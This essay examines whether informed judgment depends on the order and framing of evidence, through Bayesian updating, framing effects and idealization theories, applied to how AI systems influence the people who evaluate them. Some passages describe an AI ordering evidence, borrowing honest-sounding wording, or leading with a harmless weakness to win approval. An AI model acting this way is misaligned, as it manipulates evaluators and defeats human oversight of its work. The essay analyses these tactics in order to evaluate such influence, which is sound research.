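# Does informed judgment depend on the order and framing of the evidence?

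## Why the route to an informed judgment can matter

People and AI language models often reach different conclusions from the same evidence when its order or wording changes. Psychologists study these shifts to learn how judgment works. The shifts also matter for full-information accounts in philosophy, which say that what is good for someone is what they would want if fully and vividly informed. Such an account needs the informed person to want something definite, and they might not if their wants depended on how the information was presented. AI systems explain, recommend and argue, so AI safety researchers want to distinguish influence that improves a person's judgment from influence that only changes it.

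Suppose an AI explains its finished work to an evaluator, the person or model whose judgment the AI informs or tries to change. The evaluator would have rejected the work before the explanation but accepts it afterwards. The change of verdict looks the same whether the evaluator learned something or the AI merely talked them into it.

When researchers already know the right answers, they can check whether the way evidence is presented makes judgments more accurate. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI models judged candidate answers with and without explanations. On average, plausible explanations made the judges more likely to accept an answer but did not clearly improve their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Text that was written like an explanation but said nothing about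 the item made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, which suggests that the plausible explanations were persuasive partly because of their content. But an evaluator reviewing a plan or a policy usually has no answer key and needs some other standard.

### The informed-judgment test

One proposed test of influence on an evaluator replaces the answer key with the judgment the evaluator would reach if better informed. The influence passes if it moved the verdict toward that judgment and fails if it moved the verdict away.

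The standard behind this test appeared early in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) imagine a person with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding biases. Alignment could then mean that an AI gives the answer this person would give. They connect this to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. But they doubt that the idea is well defined for actual humans. Following the economist Robert Sugden, they reject the view that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside, hidden by psychological errors.

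Nobody can run that procedure, so a usable test needs a stand-in. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what the public would think with more time and information. A random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups, question competing experts, and state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals, drawn from a set of 65, with one of six language models, and the rest chatted with a model about travel. Across proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations were positively correlated with the shifts in four earlier deliberative polls, while the travel group showed no such association.

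This is reasonable evidence that the models did not push opinion in some direction of their own. It is weaker evidence that they moved people toward *the* informed view, because a deliberative poll is only one way of becoming informed. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the briefing material and cannot do so from a "view from nowhere". They also allow that a model might inform someone better than a poll would, and so move them in the opposite direction from the poll. The two procedures differed in the spread of opinion, which averages do not show. The polls narrowed the spread, while it widened after the conversations with models, although the difference between that widening and the change in the travel group fell just short of statistical significance.

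A verdict can move "toward" an informed judgment only if there is a definite judgment for it to move toward. Suppose an evaluator would approve a plan after hearing all the evidence in one order but reject it after hearing the same evidence in another. An AI that brings about approval has then moved the verdict toward one informed conclusion and away from the other. Worse, an AI that controls the order can choose which of the two conclusions it will later be measured against.

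Judging influence by hindsight has the same problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) evaluates influence by whether a person, looking back from their later preferences, still supports the course that events took. If the influence helped form those preferences, an AI could lead two people to opposite views and both could approve in hindsight. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI can change. Every definition either erred toward permitting undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious.

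One possible alternative is to assess how people are persuaded rather than the judgment they reach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, largely takes this approach. Claude may change minds only through "legitimate epistemic actions" such as sharing evidence and giving sound arguments, and must avoid deceptive framing and selective emphasis. These rules exclude many forms of influence, but they don't determine which of two true and relevant facts should come first. They also still rely on the idea of an informed person, since Anthropic defines deception partly by what people would not consent to "if they understood what was happening".

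### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator must decide whether to approve an AI's plan to move a hospital's appointment records to a new database over one weekend. A full rehearsal on copied data finished without an error, which favours approval. But if the real move fails partway, staff will have to work from paper for two days. The evaluator will hear both facts, and only their order is undecided.

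An evaluator who hears about the rehearsal first may see a tested plan with a tolerable risk, and approve it. If the same evaluator had heard about the paper records first, the plan might have seemed dangerous and the rehearsal might have offered little reassurance.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Path | One particular order and wording in which an evaluator takes in a fixed body of evidence and arguments | The evaluator hears about the rehearsal and then about the paper records. |
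| Endpoint | The judgment an evaluator holds at the end of a path | Having heard both facts, the evaluator approves the plan. |
| Path dependence | The same evidence leads to different endpoints along different paths | One order ends in approval and the other in rejection. |
| Idealization procedure | A specified way of improving a judgment, such as supplying all relevant facts or allowing unlimited time to reflect | The hospital gives the evaluator both facts in writing and as long as they like to think. |
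| Canonical endpoint | A single endpoint that an idealization procedure fixes whichever path the evaluator takes | After thinking it over, the evaluator approves no matter which fact came first. |
| Order effect | A change in judgment that comes from reordering the evidence; primacy favours early items and recency favours late ones | An evaluator prone to primacy approves when the rehearsal comes first, and one prone to recency approves when it comes last. |
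| Anchoring | The pull of a number or opinion met earlier on a later estimate, even when it is irrelevant | The evaluator puts the chance of failure higher after seeing a file number that ends in 90 than after seeing one that ends in 10. |
| Framing effect | A change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts or options in different words | The evaluator approves a plan with a "95% chance of success" and rejects it when the same plan has a "5% chance of failure". |

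Similar effects occur when language models make the judgments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Wording also affects models' judgments. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), one model often picked the same text whether it was choosing the better or the worse of two.

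### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration of a framing effect in people is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs, treating the scientific estimates of their consequences as exact. One group of 152 read the options in terms of lives saved, and another group of 155 read them in terms of deaths.

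| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Saved" | Program A: 200 people will be saved. **72% chose this.** | Program B: a 1/3 probability that all 600 will be saved and a 2/3 probability that none will. **28% chose this.** |
| "Die" | Program C: 400 people will die. **22% chose this.** | Program D: a 1/3 probability that nobody will die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will. **78% chose this.** |

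If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so Tversky and Kahneman treat A and C as the same program, and B and D as the same program. Yet the majority chose the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Each respondent saw only one version, so the percentages show that the wording changed what a group of similar people chose, not that any individual reversed a choice. The majority preference also reversed in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

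Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. People measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. When the options are described in lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths, so saving 200 people feels like more than a third of saving 600, and the certain option looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they are described in deaths, the reference point is zero deaths, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better.

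This result is awkward for the informed-judgment test because respondents in both groups already had the options, the outcomes and exact probabilities. Supplying all the relevant facts, the most obvious idealization procedure, would have added nothing to the problem as stated. However, respondents answered brief questionnaires in a classroom, and the two groups might have converged if they had spent longer considering both wordings. Whether they would have depends on why the wording affected their answers.

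### Three sources of path dependence

Sometimes the cause is a plain error of reasoning. Tversky and Kahneman asked another 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of them. Added up, that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. In a scaled-down version with real money, 60% still picked the worse pair. But when 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. An evaluator in the hospital case who has half forgotten the rehearsal by the time the talk turns to paper records is making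 the same sort of error, and a page with both facts side by side may be all the help they need.

Order and wording can also carry information. An evaluator who knows that advocates tend to lead with their best point can sensibly draw conclusions from which fact the AI chooses to mention first. The choice of what to mention at all is also informative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane and truthfully tells them about recent crashes, which the friend will take to mean that this flight is unusually dangerous. The signal is more helpful in the method that Irving and Askell propose, where two AI systems debate before a human judge who hears only one of many possible lines of argument. If both debaters are good, each has picked its strongest available replies, so the line the judge hears is evidence that the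 others would have ended the same way. An evaluator who responds to signals like these has made no mistake, because the two paths, strictly, no longer contain the same total evidence. In the hospital case, a coin toss removes the signal, because an evaluator who knows that chance decided which fact came first also knows that the order gives no information about the plan.

That leaves conflicts in the evaluator's own views that the evidence does not settle. The evaluator at the hospital may care about both better record-keeping and never leaving staff without records, and may never have worked out how much risk to one is worth accepting for the other. Whichever fact comes first makes one of these concerns more prominent, and no further fact about the database would determine how to weigh them. Tversky and Kahneman suspect something similar in the disease problem. They compare a decision-maker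 who discovers a framing effect with a traveller who notices that the relative height of two peaks changes with the vantage point. The traveller knows that some of these impressions must be wrong, because the mountains have a true height. Preferences have no such objective standard, and in the disease problem, they write, "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

All three causes can produce the same pair of verdicts, but they have very different implications for the test. An error can hide a single informed conclusion without giving any reason to doubt that one exists. If the order itself carries information, the difference between the verdicts disappears once the evaluator counts that information as evidence. An unsettled conflict is more serious, because there may be no single informed conclusion to reach. Randomizing the order and presenting the facts side by side help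 to separate these cases, though a difference that remains after both could still come from a subtler mistake.

Four views compete on what the informed-judgment test can then rely on:

- An ideal reasoner's conclusion depends only on the total evidence, since Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the same result in any order, and so different endpoints from the same evidence point to a mistake.
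- People are not ideal reasoners, but a procedure of reflection that someone has specified in enough detail still fixes one endpoint for each of them, and the test can use that one.
- No endpoint is privileged, because equally good paths can end in different judgments and nothing outside the evaluator's own choice ranks one above the others.
- Even if there is no single endpoint, the range of endpoints, meaning the set that an evaluator could reach over all acceptable paths, can serve as a standard, because it rules out verdicts that none of those paths would produce.

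## An ideal reasoner's conclusion depends only on the total evidence

The case for the Bayesian view starts from a picture of belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a claim is their confidence that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a coherent person's credences obey the laws of probability. When such a person becomes certain of a new fact E, a rule called strict conditionalization tells them how to adjust everything else. Their new credence in any hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H on the supposition that E is true:

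new P(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose the reasoner then learns a further fact F and applies the rule again. Their credence in H becomes P(H and E and F) / P(E and F). It would be the same if they had learned F before E, because "E and F" and "F and E" are the same claim. An updating rule with this property is called commutative.

In the hospital case, let H be the claim that the database plan is worth its risks, and suppose the evaluator starts with a credence of 1/2 in H. They think a clean rehearsal is four times as likely if H is true as if it is false, and the prospect of two days on paper after a failure is half as likely if H is true as if it is false. The numbers 4 and 1/2 are likelihood ratios. If the evaluator writes their credence as odds, they can update on each piece of evidence by multiplying their current odds by its likelihood ratio.

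| Order | At the start | After one fact | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rehearsal, then paper records | 0.50 (odds 1:1) | 0.80 (odds 4:1) | 0.67 (odds 2:1) |
| Paper records, then rehearsal | 0.50 (odds 1:1) | 0.33 (odds 1:2) | 0.67 (odds 2:1) |

The values in the middle column differ a great deal, so commutativity protects evaluators from order effects only if they hear all the evidence before giving a verdict. If an AI asks for approval right after describing the rehearsal, the evaluator is at 0.80 and hasn't heard the rest, so theorems about total evidence don't apply.

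The table also assumes that knowing one fact leaves the likelihood ratio of the other unchanged, but order doesn't affect the final odds even without this assumption. Suppose the same team had run two rehearsals on the same copied data. Whichever report the evaluator hears first might multiply the odds by 4, and the other by only 1.25. The odds rise by a factor of 5 either way. The evaluator gives the second report less weight to avoid counting the same information twice, though an onlooker might mistake this for primacy.

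One argument for obeying the rule is that people who plan to update differently will accept bets that lose them money. Suppose the evaluator agrees beforehand that order is irrelevant and that both facts together would put them at 2/3. In practice they give more weight to whichever fact comes last, ending at 0.8 if it is the rehearsal and 0.5 if it is the paper records. A bookmaker trades tickets that pay $90 if the plan proves worth its risks. Before the meeting, the bookmaker buys a ticket from the evaluator for $60, with the sale void unless both facts come out and the rehearsal comes last. The bookmaker also sells the evaluator a ticket for $60, with that sale void unless both facts come out and the paper records come last. The evaluator thinks both prices are fair. If the rehearsal comes last, the evaluator will pay $72 to buy back the first ticket, and the bookmaker makes $12. If the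 paper records come last, the evaluator will sell the second ticket back for $45, and the bookmaker makes $15. The bookmaker never loses, and a small side bet would guarantee a profit even if the facts never came out.

These bets are a variation on the Lewis–Teller Dutch book argument, named after David Lewis and Paul Teller. Other philosophers argue from accuracy instead of money. Park's *Jeffrey Conditionalization and Value Changes* extends an accuracy argument from evidence that is certain to evidence that leaves some doubt. The betting argument is strong against the evaluator just described, who had already agreed that order was irrelevant, but weaker against someone who thinks order matters and therefore never offered the bookmaker the same price for both tickets.

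### Evidence that leaves some doubt

Strict conditionalization needs the evaluator to become certain of something. Much evidence isn't like that. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth in dim light may come away thinking it is probably green, without being able to name any fact that they are now sure of. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. The experience moves the person's credence in E to some new value x, and the rest of their opinions follow:

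new P(H) = P(H | E) · x + P(H | not E) · (1 − x)

When x is 1, this is strict conditionalization again. When x is lower, order starts to matter. Someone looking at a jellybean in bad light might begin with credence 0.1 that it is red, then move to 0.8 after one glimpse and 0.9 after another. If they feed the same two numbers into Jeffrey's rule in the opposite order, they go from 0.1 to 0.9 and finish at 0.8, because each input overwrites the one before.

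When the inputs concern different claims, the last input still fixes the probability of its own claim, but the earlier one also affects the result. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* gives an example with four possible states, whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Let E be the claim that the first or second state holds, and F the claim that the first or fourth does. Setting the probability of E to 0.5 and then that of F to 0.5 leaves E at about 0.49 and F at 0.5. Doing the same in the opposite order leaves E at 0.5 and F at about 0.45. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such updates give the same result in either order if and only if neither changes the credences that the other sets.

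An ideal reasoner who used Jeffrey's rule this way would be path dependent, which conflicts with the view that path dependence comes from mistakes. Wagner argues that people who find this result disturbing assume that a person learns the same thing from two experiences if both leave them with the same credence. But the credence someone ends up with depends on everything they knew before as well as on the new experience. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s.

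In 1978, Hartry Field separated what an experience contributes from what the person already believed. He fixed the factor by which the experience multiplies their odds, rather than the credence it leaves them with. The jellybean glimpse that moved credence from 0.1 to 0.8 moved the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. The one that moved it from 0.8 to 0.9 moved the odds from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. In the reverse order, the same factors take the person from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.9.

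| What stays fixed when the glimpses change places | Original order | Reversed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The credence after each glimpse | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 |
| The factor by which each glimpse multiplies the odds | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 |

Wagner later proved that matching odds factors are sufficient for Jeffrey updates to commute and, apart from some special cases, necessary. The factors must be ratios of odds. Jeffrey once tried multiplying probabilities by a fixed ratio of new to old, but Wagner shows that this fails because a ratio of 2, for example, would take a credence already above 1/2 past 1. In Jeffrey's own example, the intermediate step produces "probabilities" that add up to 441/437.

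The same result applies to other people's opinions, which make up much of what any evaluator hears. Suppose someone with credence 0.4 consults two equally competent colleagues, one at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and averages their credence with each colleague's in turn. They finish at 0.4 if they talk to the colleague at 0.8 first and at 0.55 if they talk to the colleague at 0.2 first. Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* uses conflicts of this kind to argue against the usual understanding of the view that people should move toward peers who disagree with them. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* (2025) shows that multiplying odds avoids the problem, and in this example it gives 0.4 in both orders.

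Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that multiplying odds is the only method meeting four conditions that always commutes with Jeffrey's rule. The method must treat the two parties symmetrically, respond to small changes without jumps, leave two undecided people undecided, and, when one person is undecided, give a higher result the more confident the other is. They acknowledge that the symmetry condition is the restrictive one, since one party often knows more. Still, averaging is a natural way to combine two opinions, and an evaluator who averages with one adviser at a time gives whoever schedules the meetings some control over the conclusion.

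Field's repair has its own problem, because he thought of the factor as belonging to the sensory experience itself. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that someone who kept repeating the same dim glimpse would then become almost certain. With a factor of 2.25, ten identical glimpses would raise a person's probability from 0.1 to above 0.99, though they'd have learned hardly anything after the first. Wagner instead attaches the factor to what the person learns, so a repeated glance from which they learn nothing has a factor of 1. That is sensible, but the factor now depends on what the person has already seen. Someone still has to judge how much each item adds, and the mathematics guarantees order independence only if those judgments are consistent.

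### Are the reversed inputs really reversed experiences?

Another defence keeps Jeffrey's rule unchanged. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, accepts that swapping the inputs can change the result but denies that this swaps the experiences. In the jellybean example, if a glimpse moves someone's probability for red from 0.8 to 0.9, the jellybean must have looked somewhat red. In the reversed sequence, the input of 0.9 comes first and raises the probability from 0.1. That multiplies the odds by 81, which would take a far more vivid look at a red jellybean. The input of 0.8 then lowers the probability from 0.9, so that glimpse must have counted against red. The two sequences use the same two numbers but describe four different glimpses. If the requirement is that the order of the experiences shouldn't matter, Jeffrey's rule hasn't violated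 it.

Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that this defence concedes too much. In strict conditionalization, the input is what the person learns, so they can tell from the inputs alone whether two sequences contain the same information. If Lange is right, they can't do this with Jeffrey's rule, because its inputs already mix the new experience with earlier beliefs. The order independence that matters then holds among experiences, which the rule never represents. Cassell concludes that the framework is defective either way, because its inputs either fail to commute or are the wrong kind of input to test for commutativity.

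Her objection matters for anyone checking an evaluator for path dependence. An auditor can record the numbers an evaluator reported after each item, but on Lange's account the auditor can't tell from those numbers whether two evaluators had the same evidence. To tell a real order effect from a difference in experience, the auditor would need to know how each item struck each evaluator, independently of what that evaluator already believed. This is easier for written evidence than for glimpses, because the auditor can at least confirm that both evaluators read the same words.

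### Commutativity against holism

So far, nobody has learned anything that changes what an earlier item of evidence was worth. In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg argues that Bayesian updating faces a dilemma when background beliefs can change. Philosophers want an updating rule to satisfy both commutativity and holism, the principle that what an experience supports depends on the person's background beliefs. Weisberg argues that neither strict conditionalization nor Jeffrey's version can satisfy both.

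Gallow illustrates the problem with an example in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*. Sabeen is about to look at a cube. A coin toss determined whether it is red or green, and a separate die roll determined whether the room has normal lighting or a trick light that can make things look any colour. Her credence is 0.5 that the cube is red and 0.9 that the lighting is normal. The cube looks red, and her credence that it is red rises to 0.95. Then she sees the trick light. She has lost her only reason for thinking that the cube is red, so her credence should drop back to 0.5.

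If Sabeen treats her look at the cube as a change in her credence about its colour, Jeffrey's rule doesn't allow later news about the lighting to lower that credence. The rule is rigid, meaning that an update on colour doesn't change any of her credences conditional on red or conditional on green. Both before and after the look, she gives the trick light a 0.1 chance whether the cube is red or green. Colour and lighting therefore remain independent for her, so news about the lighting leaves her credence about the colour at 0.95.

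Suppose instead that she sees the trick light before she looks at the cube. If she respects holism, she learns nothing about the cube's color from looking, and her confidence that it is red stays at 0.5. The same two experiences lead to 0.95 in one order and 0.5 in the other, so commutativity fails. She could restore it with Field's method by multiplying her odds by 19 when the cube looks red, whatever she believes about the lighting. Both orders would then end at 0.95, but she would be 95% confident that the cube is red because of a look she knows is uninformative, which violates holism.

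| Sabeen's rule | Cube, then trick light | Trick light, then cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jeffrey's rule, with an input that depends on her background beliefs | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Jeffrey's rule, with a fixed odds factor of 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gallow's rule | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The obvious reply is that Sabeen should conditionalize on the fact that the cube *looks* red and let her other beliefs determine what that shows. This works if she thinks a trick light is equally likely to make the cube look red or green. Strict conditionalization then raises her credence that the cube is red to 0.95 and returns it to 0.5 when she sees the trick light. An evaluator at the hospital can likewise update on "the AI reported a clean rehearsal" instead of "the rehearsal was clean". If they later learn that the AI misread the log, they can undo the report's effect on their conclusion.

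Gallow grants that the reply handles the trick light but thinks the same problem comes back. Sabeen might discover that somebody has given her a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. She would then have reason to doubt that the cube looks red. If she retreated to the belief that it seems to look red, she might learn of another drug that makes her a bad judge of that too. Someone who thinks that a person can never be wrong about how things look will stop the regress at the belief that the cube looks red. The dilemma doesn't apply to them, since Weisberg's argument shows only that holism and conditionalization conflict, not that holism is true.

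Gallow's own rule changes what counts as an input. An experience provides a list of pairs, each of which says what the evidence is if a certain background theory is true. For Sabeen, if the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If the light is a trick, she has no evidence about colour at all. She splits her credence according to the background theories, conditionalizes separately inside each one, and adds up the results:

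new P(H) = P(H | t₁ and e₁) · P(t₁) + P(H | t₂ and e₂) · P(t₂) + …

Here each t is a background theory and each e is the evidence she has if that theory is true. Her credence in red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Her credence in red given the trick-light theory has stayed at 0.5, so her overall credence in red becomes 0.5 when she sees the light.

Gallow shows that she would go wrong by conditionalizing on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". Doing so would rule out a green cube in normal light, which would lower her credence in normal lighting from 9/10 to 9/11. Her credence would fall by the same amount if the cube looked green. A bookmaker who knew this could sell her a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal for $99 before she looked, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, making $9 whatever she saw.

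If Sabeen applies Gallow's rule to one experience, discards the details and then applies it to the next, the rule doesn't generally commute, so her final credences can depend on the order of the experiences. It commutes only if she keeps her original credences and a full record of her theory-and-evidence pairs, and recalculates from the beginning whenever something new arrives. With strict conditionalization, she can safely discard the evidence after each update because the new credences contain everything she needs. If later evidence can undermine earlier evidence in the way holists describe, order independence requires remembering the earlier evidence. A human evaluator who comes out of an hour-long briefing with a general impression that the plan is sound has kept something closer to the updated credences than to the full record.

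Several philosophers deny that a new rule is necessary. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applies Jeffrey's rule to the wrong set of possibilities, one for which rigidity plainly fails. Sabeen could assign new credences to all four combinations of colour and lighting: 0.9 to red in normal light, 0.05 to red under the trick light, 0.05 to green under the trick light, and zero to green in normal light. Her credence in red is then 0.95, and it falls to 0.5 when she sees the trick light. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* argues that Gallow's rule is a special case of Jeffrey's and is itself rigid. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also reject the conclusion that Bayesian updating cannot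 handle undermined evidence.

These replies are persuasive about the formal conflict. If the possibilities are divided finely enough, the orthodox rules can give Sabeen the right answer in both orders. But she had to work out the four numbers before she could enter them, and she did that by thinking about trick lights, which is not a step in Jeffrey's rule. The rule also doesn't exclude absurd inputs. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* gives the example of someone who looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will collapse. The new belief is irrational, but the person can still enter it into Jeffrey's rule and adjust the rest of their opinions without error.

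### When two paths carry different evidence

Two paths that seem to contain the same evidence sometimes don't. Two drivers may each see a red light and a green light, but the one who sees the light turn green learns that it is now green, and the one who sees it turn red learns that it is now red. Lange discusses a case from Roger Rosenkrantz in which a child has knocked over a jar of paint and watches a parent's face. A scowl that turns into laughter is good news for the child, but laughter that turns into a scowl is not. Lange replies that these are different pieces of evidence, not the same evidence in two orders.

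Order can also change the evidence itself. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine someone interviewing two pundits, one of whom gives serious opinions if consulted first but takes offence at coming second and says wild things, so reversing the order changes the testimony. The same might happen with a human expert briefing a hospital committee, or with a language model that writes its second argument in response to the evaluator's reaction to its first. A strict test of order effects therefore has to fix the text in advance.

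How someone learns a fact can matter even if the fact stays the same. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) describes Al and Betty each tossing a coin, and an observer learning that at least one landed heads. In one version, a curtain hides both coins and someone holds up a sign to tell the observer that they did not both land tails. The observer should give a probability of 1/3 to both being heads, because three equally likely combinations remain. In another version, the observer sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. If Cleo has tossed a third coin, the probability that all three landed heads is 1/6 in the first version and 1/4 in the second.

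Orthodox Bayesians would attribute the difference to the evidence, which includes how the observer found out that at least one coin landed heads. Yablo thinks there is nothing definitively wrong with this, but prefers a rule that lets the way a claim is true affect the update directly. Under this rule, two statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances can support different conclusions. For example, "No Fs are G" and "No Gs are F" are equivalent, but we check the first by looking through the Fs and the second by looking through the Gs. If Yablo is right, even an ideal reasoner could respond to wording, and we would need to reexamine some framing effects that look like errors. The coin example doesn't establish this, though, because the orthodox method also gives 1/3 and 1/2 once the observer includes what they saw.

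Wording can also carry information simply because somebody chose it. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), argue that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. People are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it used to be full and half full if it used to be empty. Both phrases describe the same amount of water, but listeners can infer from the choice something about the glass's history or about what the speaker thinks is normal.

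How much the wording affects an ideal reasoner depends on the speaker's habits. Suppose the hospital evaluator has heard both facts and puts the probability that the move is worth its risks at 2/3. A consultant now describes the odds of the move, which the evaluator already knows, as a "95% chance of success". The evaluator believes that consultants speak of success 80% of the time when they privately think a plan is worth its risks and 40% of the time when they don't, and that they otherwise speak of failure. For simplicity, suppose the evaluator also believes that the consultant's private opinion is always correct. The word "success" then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the evaluator's probability to 0.80. If the consultant had spoken of a "5% chance of failure", the ratio would have been 1/3 and the probability would have fallen to 0.40. The choice of description might therefore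 determine whether the evaluator approves the move, without any mistake on the evaluator's part.

If a consultant or an AI speaks of success whatever its assessment of a plan, its choice of words reveals nothing about that assessment. An evaluator who mistakes such a speaker for a candid one will reason soundly from a false belief about the speaker and reach the wrong conclusion. A persuasive AI can exploit this by adopting the wording and order that a confident, honest adviser would use, and commutativity doesn't prevent it.

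The presenter's choices are also evidence about the presenter. If an AI opens with the two days of paper records, it has volunteered the main objection to its own plan, and the evaluator may reasonably trust its account of the rehearsal a little more. It may lose some of that trust if it leaves the paper records until the last minute. The evaluator hears the same two facts about the database either way, but also learns something about the AI's reliability, which changes how much weight to give the rehearsal report. The evaluator would also have to consider that an AI trained to win approval might learn to lead with a harmless weakness to gain trust.

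Leakage probably accounts for a fair share of framing effects in ordinary conversation, where speakers choose their words for reasons. It is a less convincing explanation when the description leaves little to infer. The disease problem, for instance, gave exact probabilities, although some respondents may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Leakage does not explain why any of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents picked a pair of gambles that was worse than the alternative whatever happened, since no belief about the experimenters' intentions makes that pair pay more.

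Sher and McKenzie's argument also shows only that a listener could rationally respond to a frame, not that people actually respond for that reason. An experiment could help to settle this by choosing the wording by coin toss, provided that the evaluators believe it was chosen that way and understand what that implies.

### What this gives the informed-judgment test

If an evaluator specifies everything the Bayesian rule requires, the test has a single informed credence to use as its standard. The hospital evaluator who starts at 1/2 and accepts the ratios of 4 and 1/2 has an informed credence of 0.67, whichever order the evidence comes in. An AI that left them at 0.80 by ending the briefing early moved them too far. The test's designers could calculate the informed credence without briefing the evaluator at all.

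But the rule doesn't supply the starting credence. On the same evidence, an evaluator who began at 0.2 would finish at 0.33, and one who began at 0.8 would finish at 0.89. The rule also doesn't determine how to read each item. If the evaluator thought the threat of two days on paper was a fifth as likely for a worthwhile plan, instead of half as likely, they would finish at 0.44 rather than 0.67. Careful people who had studied the same page could arrive at either reading. Subjective Bayesianism leaves such matters largely to the individual. *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* mentions that Weisberg, in conversation, took his puzzle as a reason to abandon it for an objective version that lets people update directly on what they perceive. Such a version would need a standard for which reading is correct, and so would a test that wanted one informed judgment for everybody.

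The conclusion also depends on which hypotheses the evaluator considers. Suppose they think a genuine rehearsal would come out clean 80% of the time for a worthwhile plan and 20% of the time for a bad one, which gives the ratio of 4. Then it occurs to them that there may be a 20% chance that someone faked the log, in which case it would look clean whether or not the plan was worthwhile. The ratio falls to about 2.3, and their final credence falls to 0.54. Conditionalization redistributes credence among possibilities the evaluator has already thought of, but it doesn't specify what to do when a new one comes to mind. An AI might therefore gain an advantage by choosing which possibilities to mention, even if it can't gain one from the order of the evidence.

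Finally, a decision requires more than a credence. Whether 0.67 is enough to approve the plan depends on how the evaluator weighs a better database against the risk of two days on paper. An evaluator who has never decided how to weigh the two could update perfectly and still reach a verdict that depends on which fact came first.

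## A well-specified procedure of reflection fixes one endpoint

Some philosophers think an evaluator has a definite informed view even if she has never decided how to weigh a better database against two days on paper. They would find that view by asking what she would want if her knowledge and reasoning were improved in specified ways.

The motive for appealing to informed desires is that people often want things by mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Handing him box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Ignorance can also stop a desire from forming. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste.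 In both examples, information corrects the person by their own standards, without appealing to a separate standard of what they ought to want.

Fred has only one fact to learn, so order can't matter to him. Someone who needs hundreds of facts has to learn them in some order, and it is less obvious that every order would lead to the same result.

### Brandt and Railton

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt made one of the most explicit attempts to control how information reaches a person. He called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time. Brandt counts a desire as rational if and only if it would survive this procedure.

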